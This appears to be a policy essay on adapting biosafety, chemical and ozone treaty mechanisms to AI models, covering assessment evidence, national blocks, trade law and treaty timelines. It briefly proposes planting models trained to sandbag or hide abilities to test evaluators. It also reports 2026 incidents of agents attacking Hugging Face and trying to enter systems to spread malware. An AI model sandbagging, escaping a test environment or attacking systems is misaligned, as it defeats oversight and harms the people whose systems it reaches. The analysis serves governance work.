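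The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

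The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 models, but it is compatible with a moderate effect or none. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. In an analysis of all the tasks pooled together, which the researchers added afterwards, the AI group's typical success rate was an estimated 1.42 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

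The trial also provides little evidence about other people or later models. The work was easier than it would be in reality, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to combine the tasks into one complete project. On the other hand, more experienced users might have got better answers from the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

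Results from other studies vary. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Chan and colleagues, who review both studies, advise against comparing such figures directly because planning an experiment and carrying it out are different skills. They also cite the criticism that trials like Hong's understate the danger because hands-on skill matters less than people assume. An authority could therefore see evidence of almost no effect or of a fourfold improvement in accuracy, depending on which study the applicant included in its notice.

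### 270 days and seven weeks

Under the Cartagena Protocol, an importing state has 270 days to decide on a new organism. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into an index of AI capabilities. Models have led that index for a median of roughly seven weeks. At that rate, an authority that took 270 days to decide on each new leader would have five or six cases open at once, mostly about models that competitors had already overtaken.

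The comparison is a little unfair to the biosafety procedure. A model that loses first place stays on the market, and a hospital may use it for years. The index also covers all companies together, so no single developer would send a notice every seven weeks. But updates like the one to GPT-4o might also need assessing, so an authority could have more cases than there are leading models.

Good evidence takes time as well. Hong and colleagues started their trial on 26 June 2025 and dated their paper 18 February 2026, 237 days later. That would just fit within the Cartagena period, but companies released two new models while the participants were still in the laboratory, and several more leading models had probably appeared by the time the paper came out. If Ghana had asked an applicant for such a trial, the wait for results would not have counted towards the period. Ghana could then have decided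 more than a year after the notice, using data about an outdated model.

Evaluators already rely on earlier assessments when a new model is only a small improvement on previous ones. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, such as automated AI research. When it later evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, judged the model to be an incremental improvement of this kind, and applied its earlier conclusion. A protocol could save a lot of time by allowing the same approach, but the authority would still need to do a full assessment at fixed points, because small improvements can add up.

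### The case that assessment is feasible

Supporters of assessment can reply that it doesn't require listing every use of a model. An authority could ask whether the model gives substantial help with a few very serious harms, and whether its safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them. Chan and colleagues similarly want evaluators to prioritize capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Article 16 of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity, is a modest precedent, since it requires parties to cooperate in identifying specific traits, as well as whole organisms, that may harm biodiversity.

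The EU code would help with this approach because it requires a company to describe the risk both with the safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities brought out. A regulator can then see how much the risk depends on the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the regulator should probably ignore most of them. Chan and colleagues describe how the developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

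Testing for a few severe dangers also leaves out much of what a receiving state may care about. A model could pass every test on weapons and still give bad medical advice in Twi. An authority would have to choose a few important local uses to test separately, and it would still miss others.

The first assessment also does not have to be final. Under the EU code, a company has to keep monitoring its model after release and update its report when a serious incident or a significant change undermines the original reasoning. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It also has to give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These are better terms than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

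Repeated assessment suits AI better than a single decision after 270 days, because an early mistake need not last long. But it works only if someone can act on the new findings. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a model after release disrupts the businesses that depend on it, and that the measures now available have limited effect.

States could also share the work. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, which covers only specialised tools and is already far more than one small ministry could examine. One well-equipped team could test a model's dangerous abilities for many governments, and each government could add a short assessment of local conditions. States would probably share the technical findings more easily than the final verdict, because they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI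 evaluation gap* describes a growing consensus, even among countries that regulate AI differently, that evaluations need to predict real-world behaviour better.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle. Under the EU code, the AI Office sees the full report, except for anything national security laws require the company to remove, while the public gets at most a summary. A government outside the EU has no right to see more than the public does. A protocol could give receiving states the right to see a restricted annex, but companies would have to trust all of those states to protect its contents.

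This reply is fairly strong for severe dangers from models that a company runs on its own servers, but much weaker for open-weight models and for everyday harms that depend on local conditions.

### Experiments that could decide it

Governments could test evaluators by giving them models with known faults. A developer would train some models to hide a harmless but unusual ability, or to do badly on purpose whenever they seem to be in a test, and mix them with ordinary models. Several teams would examine all the models independently, with the access and time that a protocol would allow. If nearly all the teams found nearly all the faults, a receiving state could give substantial weight to an assessment that found none. If the teams disagreed about the same model, sharing an assessment between states would mainly spread one team's mistakes.

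A larger laboratory trial would help answer the biological question. At the success rate Hong and colleagues saw in the internet group, a trial would need roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as they had, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Easier tasks or a longer trial would produce more successes, so fewer people would be needed.

Estimates of likelihood need a different kind of evidence. Before each major release, assessors could record how probable they think certain incidents are over the following year, such as a bank fraud above a given size committed using the model. After a few years, others could check whether events rated at 10 percent had happened about one time in ten. This would require much better incident reporting than exists now, and it could not establish the probability of a catastrophe that has not yet occurred.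 If the forecasts proved poor even for common harms, a receiving state would do better to negotiate for monitoring data and the power to suspend a service than to spend 270 days on an assessment.

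## Can a receiving state's consent control a model that crosses no border post?

Citizens may still use a model after their government has assessed and refused it. Under the Cartagena Protocol, officials who refuse modified seed can turn the cargo back at a port. But a general-purpose model can arrive as answers from a foreign server, as a file or inside other software, and it can also harm people in a country where nobody uses it. Völkerrechtsblog argues that no single state can regulate such a technology effectively, since a model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds. The record of national bans suggests this is too pessimistic about online services but about right for harm that starts abroad.

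| Route | Who could notify the receiving state | What the state could refuse | How it could enforce a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's online service | The company | Access for users in the country | Orders to the company, app stores and internet providers, backed by fines |
| Downloaded weights | The developer, before publication | Possession or use, but hardly the download | Orders to local hosting firms and checks on organisations that run the model |
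| A product that contains the model | The seller or importer | Sale or use of the product | Product licences, government purchasing rules and inspections |
| Harm from abroad with no local use | The producing state or the developer | Nothing | Only the state where the model runs can stop it |

### Blocking an online service

A state's refusal is most likely to work when the company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can then block access from a whole country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. ETN's *DeepSeek on maailman eniten rajoitettu tekoälybotti*, a Finnish trade article, describes ChatGPT as the first AI service that a Western government temporarily blocked. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used personal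 data and giving people a way to object.

South Korea's privacy regulator chose a milder measure against DeepSeek in February 2025. Apple and Google removed the app from their Korean stores while the company worked on its privacy protections. People who had already downloaded the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use DeepSeek on a personal computer, according to TRT World's *DeepSeek faces global heat as South Korea pauses app download*. About 1.2 million South Koreans had used the app on their phones in one week that January, and the regulator could only advise them to delete it or keep personal information out of it. The app returned at the end of April, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters list of national measures, so the measure mostly kept new users away for about ten weeks.

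Malaysia and Indonesia went further in January 2026, when they became the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The blocks left large gaps. Malaysian internet providers interfered with the directory that connects a web address to a server, so users could get round the block by changing a setting or using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country (eWeek, *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*). Indonesia's block reportedly covered the app but not the website (eWeek).

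Both governments still got concessions. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that all three countries had restored access by late January, after X, Grok's parent company, agreed to safety measures. Carmona's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026) gives a slightly later date for Indonesia and says that the company promised in writing to comply with national law. A block that some users could get around seems to have been enough to make the company negotiate, perhaps because it did not want to lose these markets or see other governments follow.

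These governments all acted after launch, and over personal data or sexual images, which officials could see. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of whether a state could hold back a model because an assessment found a dangerous ability. A determined criminal would be more willing than an ordinary user to pay for a VPN, so a block that considerably cuts total use may hardly affect the people a government worries about most.

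A country with a small market would have less bargaining power alone. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to act together, and suggest that these countries agree on a common safety agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Companies can usually restrict access more effectively than governments, since they see accounts, payments and telephone numbers as well as network addresses. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in 2024 it began blocking developers there from reaching its models through other software. Google delayed its Gemini chatbot in the European Union over data protection. A consent rule would work best if it made the company responsible for restricting access and penalized it for careless checks. However, the rule would not help a country that wants a model the company withholds.

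The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the company to reduce a serious systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

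This power can stop a model, but a company does not need the Commission's approval to launch one in the EU. Official silence therefore in effect permits the release, whereas under the Cartagena Protocol silence does not count as consent. The lack of a consent requirement matters less for a service that the company can switch off in an afternoon than it would for seed. But the European approach is weaker against harm that happens in the first few days, and a country with a small market could not count on the same threat to work.

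### Refusing a file

A government has far fewer ways to restrict open-weight models. Australia's 2025 ban on DeepSeek in government required agencies to remove the app and any R1 model already installed on their systems (The Telegraph India's *South Korea bans DeepSeek’s artificial intelligence chatbot from local app stores*). Agencies can carry out that order because they control their own computers, but no authority has the same control over a student's laptop.

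A developer can use the licence to set a regional limit on published weights. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not give people and companies based in the European Union the right to use its models, although they may use products that others build on them. A large company will probably respect such a term because it can be sued. Someone who wants the model for fraud can download a copy from another website, and inspectors may have trouble proving where an altered version came from.

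Every state would need notice before a model is published. Refusing consent after publication would be like refusing genes that have already spread. *Agricultural Genetic Engineering, International Law and Development* (Cullet 2006) cites a study that found inserted genes in some traditional varieties of Mexican maize and concluded that they probably could not be removed.

Most people cannot run the largest models at home, so they rent computing power. A government can order hosting companies on its territory not to offer a model it has refused. It can also check hospitals, banks and schools, which have known addresses and could lose their licences. These measures would cover much ordinary use, but a user could rent a server abroad, and smaller models run on hardware that many people already own.

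### Finding the model inside a product

A state already controls many products at the point of sale. A health regulator can refuse a diagnostic program whether or not the model behind it crossed a border, and can ask the seller to name that model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection programs that a regulator could refuse in this way. The programs were trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnose patients elsewhere because that data did not include darker skin or different patterns of disease.

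General software is harder to control, as an American order illustrates. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products and tools that other companies have built with DeepSeek (Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026)). Agencies must remove the products at once and have 60 days to ask for an exception, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*.

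The phrase about other companies' tools is the difficult part. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı*, a Turkish account, relays doubts about whether it means products that call DeepSeek's model or any program written with the model's help. An agency may also use DeepSeek without knowing it, since some services pass each question to one of many models. The order does not separately mention copies an agency runs on its own servers. The security specialist Katie Moussouris reads the order as covering models hosted in the United States and considers that excessive, because local hosting removes most of the risk of sending data to China.

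Her objection applies to consent in general. A government that refuses "the model" may be objecting to where the data goes, in which case refusing only the foreign service would be enough. If it objects to what the model can do, a local copy is just as dangerous.

Conditions on use may also fail further down the supply chain. American regulators approved StarLink, a genetically modified maize, for animal feed and industrial uses but not for people to eat. Cullet describes how the trade failed to keep it separate from other maize, which led to a massive recall. A government that allowed a model for customer service but not for medical advice would have a similar problem, because the same model could do both and a software firm might build it into a product for either.

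### When nobody in the country uses the model

Even if Ghana refused the hypothetical model Lapwing and enforced that refusal perfectly, a gang in another country could still use it to trick customers of a Ghanaian bank.

The 2026 incidents went further, because some of the models had no outside users. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's own exercise. According to *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, they worked over several days and nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. That same year, AI agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, the law professor Lee mentions other incidents that developers described in July, in which models tried to get into external systems or create email accounts to distribute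 malicious software.

Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so that attack may not have required one government to notify another. But the weakness it exposed would be the same across a border. An agent on a foreign server can reach any system connected to the internet, regardless of which models a country allows its own citizens to use.

International law already gives the affected state some protection. Just Security argues that a state's duty of due diligence requires it to try to prevent or reduce the harm AI agents may cause to other states, and to companies and individuals there, whether through malfunction or misuse. This rightly places the responsibility on the state where the model runs. But due diligence is a general standard, and governments could disagree for years about which tests or safeguards it requires. A protocol could specify them.

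### Is Article 17 a better model than consent?

Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol, which requires states to warn each other about unintentional releases, comes closer to fitting these incidents than the import procedure does. It applies once a government knows of a release that is likely to do significant harm abroad. Under the text from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the notice should describe the organism, the circumstances and estimated date of the release, the possible effects and ways to manage them. Each party must also name a contact point in advance, so that officials can send a warning without first having to find the right ministry.

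In an AI version, Lapwing's developer might discover that agents have left a test environment and entered computers in three countries. It would inform its own government the same day. The government would tell the three countries which systems the agents reached, how they got in and how to recognise them, and then consult those countries about what to shut down. No country would need to have approved Lapwing or to have its own team of model evaluators.

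The duty to warn other states has a serious weakness, because a government can hardly warn them about an attack that the developer has not noticed or has kept quiet. Drafters would have to require developers to monitor their agents and report incidents within hours. They would also have to let a victim start the procedure, since the victim may be the first to find out, and set the threshold lower than "significant" harm, since nobody may know in the first hours whether an intrusion is trivial.

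Notices would raise the same security problem as public risk summaries, because details of how agents broke into a hospital network could help other attackers. Sending the details only to the affected states would leave other states with the same software exposed for longer.

The main limitation of a warning is that it comes after the release. Article 16 of the Protocol adds a duty to prevent unintentional movements, for example by requiring a risk assessment before an organism's first release. The equivalent for AI would be a check on the test environment before a developer gives agents tools and a route to the internet. Together, the two articles would do more than import decisions to address incidents like the one involving Hugging Face.

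States may also find notice easier to accept. Lee suggests that emergency safeguards may be the least that states can agree on while a global agreement takes years, and cites the channel for AI accidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. That channel is bilateral, so its warnings would not reach countries such as Ghana or Australia. A notice rule in a protocol could require its parties to warn any country they might harm, including countries outside the treaty, but it would bind a producing state only if that state joined.

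Notice can't replace consent for a hospital program that performs badly in Ghana, because the Ghanaian regulator has the local knowledge and the means to refuse it. The better design would probably keep consent for services and products, and use the Article 16 and 17 duties for agents and stolen weights.

### The Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals uses another form of consent, in which states decide only on items from a shared list of known hazards, not on every new item. It entered into force in 2004 and had 167 parties by 2025.

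Under the Rotterdam Convention (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2014), a state that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment must notify the Secretariat within ninety days of the measure taking effect. Once the Secretariat has valid notifications from two regions, an expert committee reviews the chemical and may recommend it for Annex III, the list of chemicals subject to the consent procedure. A developing country that has trouble with a severely hazardous pesticide can propose it without waiting for a second region. The Conference of the Parties then decides whether to list the chemical.

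Listing leaves the decision on imports to each party, which receives a guidance document and has nine months to say whether it will accept them, refuse them or set conditions. A state that refuses must also stop imports from every other source and end its own production for domestic use, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a local manufacturer.

The exporting state then has to make its companies comply with the receiving state's decision. Mackenzie and colleagues found no such explicit duty in the Cartagena Protocol, but this duty would be the most valuable part to copy for AI. Ghana cannot inspect a data centre in another country, but that country's regulator can order the company to close the service to Ghanaian users.

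Rotterdam also has a more moderate rule for when a state does not respond. Exporters generally may not ship the chemical to that state for a year, unless it has already registered or used the chemical or gives explicit consent. The same rule for AI models would protect a small authority that had fallen behind, but it would not keep a model out indefinitely.

The procedure is slow, however. Even after listing, up to 21 months can pass before an exporter must obey a refusal: nine for importing states to respond, up to six until the Secretariat next circulates the responses, and six for the exporting state to enforce them. Italy and South Korea both acted against DeepSeek's app within weeks of each other in 2025, which might have satisfied a two-region rule if South Korea's suspension had counted as a severe restriction. DeepSeek would have released a later model before other states had responded.

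Politics has delayed some listings for far longer. The Conference can add a chemical to Annex III only by consensus, so a single party can block a listing. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the best-known case. The parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), but have never listed it.

The group of opponents has changed. In 2011 it included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada had left the group by 2023. *UN Convention Defiled*, an article by Kazan-Allen for a campaign against asbestos, names Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan as opponents that year. Six parties objected again in 2025. Chrysotile will be on the agenda again at the next meeting, tentatively due in Panama City in April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

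In 2023, some governments tried to get around the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the Conference could not agree to list. The Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Proposal to amend the Rotterdam Convention* (2023) explains that parties to the amended treaty could have added a chemical to the annex by a three-fourths vote. Only states that ratified the amendment would have been bound by it. The amendment itself needed a three-fourths majority and narrowly missed it.

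Any country can still ban chrysotile by itself, but without a listing it can't use the shared procedure, and exporting states have no duty to enforce its decision. An AI treaty with the same consensus rule would let a producing state keep its own company's model off the list, and the countries that most needed help with enforcement would not get it. Drafters should therefore settle the voting rule at the start, because the states that benefit from a veto are unlikely to give it up later.

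Another part of the Convention avoids this problem by requiring a notice that no other government can veto. A state that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home must notify the importing country before its companies first export it there, and again each year, even if the chemical is not on the list. Under a similar rule for AI, a producing state that restricted a model on its own territory for safety reasons would have to tell every country where the company still offered it.

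### What trade law allows

A refusal may also lead the company's home state to file a complaint under WTO rules. The main precedent is *EC-Biotech*, which the United States, Canada and Argentina brought against the European Communities in 2003. European authorities had approved no modified crops for several years, without ever formally adopting a ban.

The WTO panel ruled in 2006 that this de facto moratorium had caused "undue delay", contrary to the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. It also ruled against six member states' bans on crops that the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether modified crops are safe or whether a state may require approval before sale.

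The Europeans had asked the panel to take the Cartagena Protocol into account. The panel replied that it did not have to, because the Protocol did not bind every WTO member, and none of the three complainants had ratified it. The Protocol's text could not have settled the conflict, because one line of its preamble says that it does not change the parties' rights and duties under existing agreements, and the next says that this does not make it subordinate to them. The Rotterdam Convention contains two similar sentences.

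A government that stays silent, as the biosafety rule on implied consent allows, could therefore still lose a trade case to an exporting state outside the Protocol. An AI protocol would carry the same risk if a major producing state did not join.

The agreement applied in *EC-Biotech* would rarely apply to AI, since it deals mainly with pests, diseases and contaminated food. Which rules apply instead depends on whether access to a model is a good or a service. A medical scanner containing a model is a good, so a government that restricts it must not discriminate between countries, and its technical rules must not limit trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim such as health or security.

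Online access to Lapwing looks more like a service, and a state's duty to keep its market open to foreign services depends largely on what it has promised in each sector. In Antigua's case over online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its market and that a ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero. A state that had promised open trade in computer services might face the same argument if it blocked a foreign model. It could invoke exceptions for public order, health, privacy or security, but it would have to apply the refusal even-handedly. If it required authorisation in a sector it had opened, it would also have to decide on applications within a reasonable time.

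Downloaded weights are the unclear case. WTO members have discussed the treatment of electronic transmissions since 1998 without agreeing whether they are goods, services or something else, and a free download may involve no sale at all.

Some trade agreements also limit what a consent procedure can require. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale, although a regulator may ask for it in a specific investigation. It is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code, so a consent procedure that required every notice to include them could provoke a dispute.

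A state could probably defend a refusal under trade law if the refusal rests on a published assessment, is issued on time and applies equally to domestic models. Enforcement of trade law has also weakened, because the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019. A small country may worry less about losing a case than about a powerful trading partner retaliating without a ruling.

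### Measuring what a refusal does

Governments could learn much more from the next block than from earlier ones. The company could report how many people in the country used the service before and after, identifying them by payment details and telephone numbers as well as network addresses. Independent researchers could track VPN use and downloads of comparable open-weight models. If use fell by 90% and stayed low for six months, withholding consent would be an effective control over online services. If most users switched to a VPN or another copy within a few weeks, withholding consent would mainly be a way to open negotiations.

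States would also need to know how much of the harm they suffer comes from use they can block. Suppose a refusal stops 80 percent of local use, and local use causes 30 percent of the serious harm from a model. The refusal would then prevent at most about 24 percent of that harm, assuming that all users are equally dangerous, and less if the dangerous ones are better at avoiding the block. Incident records could show the share of harm caused by local use if they recorded where each model was running, whether anyone in the affected country had used it, and what type of model it was.

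Notice is easier to test. Several governments could hold an unannounced exercise in which a developer reports an imaginary escape, and measure how many hours pass before the warning reaches a hospital or bank that could act on it. If the warning arrived in two hours, an Article 17 rule would be useful against fast-moving agents. If it took two weeks, the affected states would gain more from strict limits on what a developer may connect to the internet.

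## Do protocols come soon enough and keep up with the technology?

A warning rule or a right to refuse a model helps a state only if it is in place before an incident. Under a framework convention, such rules and rights would come in protocols. Past protocols have taken effect from three months to almost twenty-one years after their parent conventions, and governments have kept some of them up to date far better than others.

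### Three months or twenty-one years

| Protocol | Parent convention in force | Governments order negotiations | Text adopted | Protocol in force | Gap between the two entries into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (ozone) | September 1988 | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 months |
| Cartagena (biosafety) | December 1993 | November 1995 | January 2000 | September 2003 | 9 years 8 months |
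| Kyoto (climate) | March 1994 | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 10 years 11 months |
| Nagoya (genetic resources) | December 1993 | February 2004 | October 2010 | October 2014 | 20 years 9 months |

The last column is a crude measure of delay. Governments ordered negotiations on the Nagoya Protocol ten years after the biodiversity convention took effect, so nobody was drafting the protocol for about half of its gap. Montreal's gap is short because negotiators finished the protocol a year before its parent convention took effect. Montreal took effect less than four years after governments ordered negotiations, and Nagoya took almost eleven.

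Ratification can take longer than negotiation. Governments agreed on the text of the Kyoto Protocol in less than three years, then waited more than seven for it to take effect. The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States announced in 2001 that it would not ratify, the protocol could not meet the emissions threshold without Russia, which ratified in November 2004. An AI protocol that required ratification by the main AI-producing states would give each of them similar power over when it took effect.

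Self-contained treaties are not obviously faster than protocols. The Minamata Convention on mercury took effect in August 2017, eight and a half years after governments ordered negotiations in February 2009. The Cartagena Protocol took seven years and ten months from the order to negotiate to taking effect. One pair of treaties proves little, but it suggests that speed depends more on the subject and the interests involved than on the legal form.

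States that want an AI protocol under a global convention would first need the convention. The climate convention took effect about three years and three months after the General Assembly ordered negotiations. At that pace, a convention whose negotiations began in January 2027 would take effect in April 2030. If states started on a protocol only then, it would take effect in early 2034 at the Montreal Protocol's pace and in early 2038 at the Cartagena Protocol's. They could save much of this time by negotiating both texts together, as the ozone negotiators largely did.

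### Why the ozone protocol was fast

Delegates tried and failed to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before they adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. They asked the United Nations Environment Programme to continue the talks. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists had not yet settled the cause when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, but the discovery made delay much harder to defend.

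The protocol was also narrow, covering five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Only a few companies made these chemicals, and governments could measure production in tonnes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the substitutes.

Negotiators asked developed countries for a moderate first step, halving their use of CFCs by 1999. They also wrote a starting date of 1 January 1989 into the text, provided that at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

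A few companies train the leading AI models too, and a protocol could start with a similarly small group. But a company that has to hold back a model usually has no equivalent product to sell instead. Governments would also find it harder to agree on what to count, since the computation used in training is only a limited measure of danger.

### Tightening the limits without another ratification

The Montreal Protocol's most useful feature for AI may be its adjustment procedure, which lets the parties tighten the limits on a listed substance without a new treaty. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. A party then proposes a change, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the annual meeting. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and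 a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice of the decision.

In 1990 the parties used this procedure to replace the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. In September 2007 they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, a later group of chemicals, and the change took effect in May 2008.

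The parties cannot use the procedure to add a new substance. They need an amendment, which requires a new round of ratification. Companies had replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to ozone but strongly warm the climate. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to control hydrofluorocarbons, and it took effect in January 2019.

An AI protocol could put its compute threshold in a list that the parties adjust in the same way. Even then, a change would take about a year from proposal to effect. If algorithms kept improving at the estimated past rate, which halves the computation needed every eight months, by the end of that year developers could match a model trained at the old threshold with about a third of the computation. If the change needed ratification and took as long as Kigali, they would need only about a seventeenth. Over a period as long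 as Cartagena's, from mandate to entry into force, they would need less than one three-thousandth. The parties could reduce this problem by setting a schedule of falling thresholds in advance, much as the ozone parties set percentages for later years.

Adjustment works well when a danger grows or shrinks. It would be less useful if developers found a new way to produce the same abilities, such as having a model reason for longer when it is used or training it on another model's answers. Like hydrofluorocarbons, those methods might fall outside the list, and the parties would then have to amend the protocol and ratify the change.

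### How the biosafety rules fell behind

Legal scholars sometimes judge the strength of international rules by three measures that Kenneth Abbott and co-authors set out in 2000: obligation (the rule legally binds states), precision (its content is clear) and delegation (states have authorized another body to interpret or apply it). The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) and its protocols made rules that scored fairly well on these measures until 2010, by which time they had concluded three binding agreements on biotechnology. Since then they have produced weaker rules while the technology has advanced. Their decisions on genetic sequence data merely invite governments to give companies an incentive to pay, and the decline is even clearer in their decisions on risk assessment and synthetic biology.

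The parties to the Cartagena Protocol have added guidance on assessing risk but have never rewritten Annex III, which sets out the protocol's method. The general guidance went through over ten years of expert meetings, consultation and testing, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. In 2012 the parties commended progress on it but stressed that it "does not impose any obligations on Parties" (CBD's *Risk assessment and risk management (Articles 15 and 16)*). In 2016 they only took note of the result, and the expert group's mandate ended (CBD's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2016)).

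A gene drive is an inserted gene that copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half or so. It can then spread through a wild population within a modest number of generations. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress malaria mosquitoes. Mosquitoes can cross a border without anyone exporting them, so neighbouring countries depend heavily on the assessment made before release.

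In 2018 the parties set up a process for choosing new topics for risk assessment, as they recalled in CBD's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024). In 2022 they commissioned guidance on gene drives, with a focus on mosquitoes, and in 2024 they "welcomed" it without adopting it. The guidance is voluntary, so governments may depart from it, but it has some legal weight because Article 15 requires assessors to take recognised techniques into account. It gives little help with rodents, which some researchers want to alter.

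Third World Network, a campaign group critical of biotechnology, objects that one expert who led the early drafting of the mosquito section had ties to a project working on the same organism. This does not show that the guidance is wrong, but an AI protocol would probably face the same problem, because many of the people who understand a new technology best work for those developing it.

Modified fish move easily through open water and can breed with wild relatives, so methods designed for crops don't suit them well. The official chronology in CBD's *LM Fish* begins with a 2014 meeting that asked governments what further guidance they needed. In 2022 and 2024, the parties declined to commission guidance on fish.

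The next expert group put fish among its four top priorities. Lim reports that when government delegates discussed the group's advice in October 2025, Panama opposed any new guidance and Brazil feared that more guidance would create trade barriers. Uganda, Zimbabwe and Namibia wanted to focus on training instead. That is reasonable for a small authority, since another manual is of little use without staff to apply it.

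Meanwhile, AquaBounty, an American company, began selling a fast-growing genetically modified salmon in Canada in 2017 and announced in December 2024 that it would stop farming fish. North American regulators had assessed the salmon under their own laws, so the lack of international guidance did not leave it unregulated there. But a country that wanted such guidance before the fish reached the market would not have had it.

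**Synthetic biology** is a broad term for designing or rebuilding biological parts and organisms. Governments set up an expert group on it in 2014, according to Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026). In 2018 they agreed that the convention needed regular horizon-scanning, a systematic search for new developments that might require a response. A wider expert group then carried out one round and chose five priorities, including vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals and the use of AI in synthetic biology.

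In 2024 the parties only noted the group's work, without mentioning its priorities, and focused mainly on a plan to help countries build their own capacity. Third World Network says the opponents of continued horizon-scanning were largely states that grow and export modified organisms. Some assessment continued through a new expert group, which studied risks and benefits and met in Montreal in May 2026. But governments had cut back horizon-scanning just as AI was beginning to change the field.

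### What governments decided in Yerevan

The parties to the Cartagena Protocol held their twelfth meeting in Yerevan from 19 to 30 October 2026, alongside the convention's conference (Convention on Biological Diversity). Their negotiating draft, published by CBD, would have commissioned voluntary guidance on modified fish and microorganisms. It also proposed technical notes on two other topics, including the use of modified organisms in the regions where a crop originated.

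The draft on synthetic biology was less settled. CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026), the text that advisers sent from Nairobi in August, still had brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, around the choice between adopting the action plan and taking note of it, and even around the word "voluntary". Third World Network attributes the lack of agreement to a shortage of time and major differences between the parties.

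Governments adopted about fifty decisions, including some on both subjects, according to Down To Earth. This was progress after the deadlock of 2025. But even the more ambitious options in these drafts would have produced only voluntary guidance and a capacity-building plan. They would not have changed Annex III or placed any new duty on those who release organisms. If the parties did approve guidance on fish, it will come well over a decade after they first asked whether it was needed. Their next regular meeting is in Quito in 2028.

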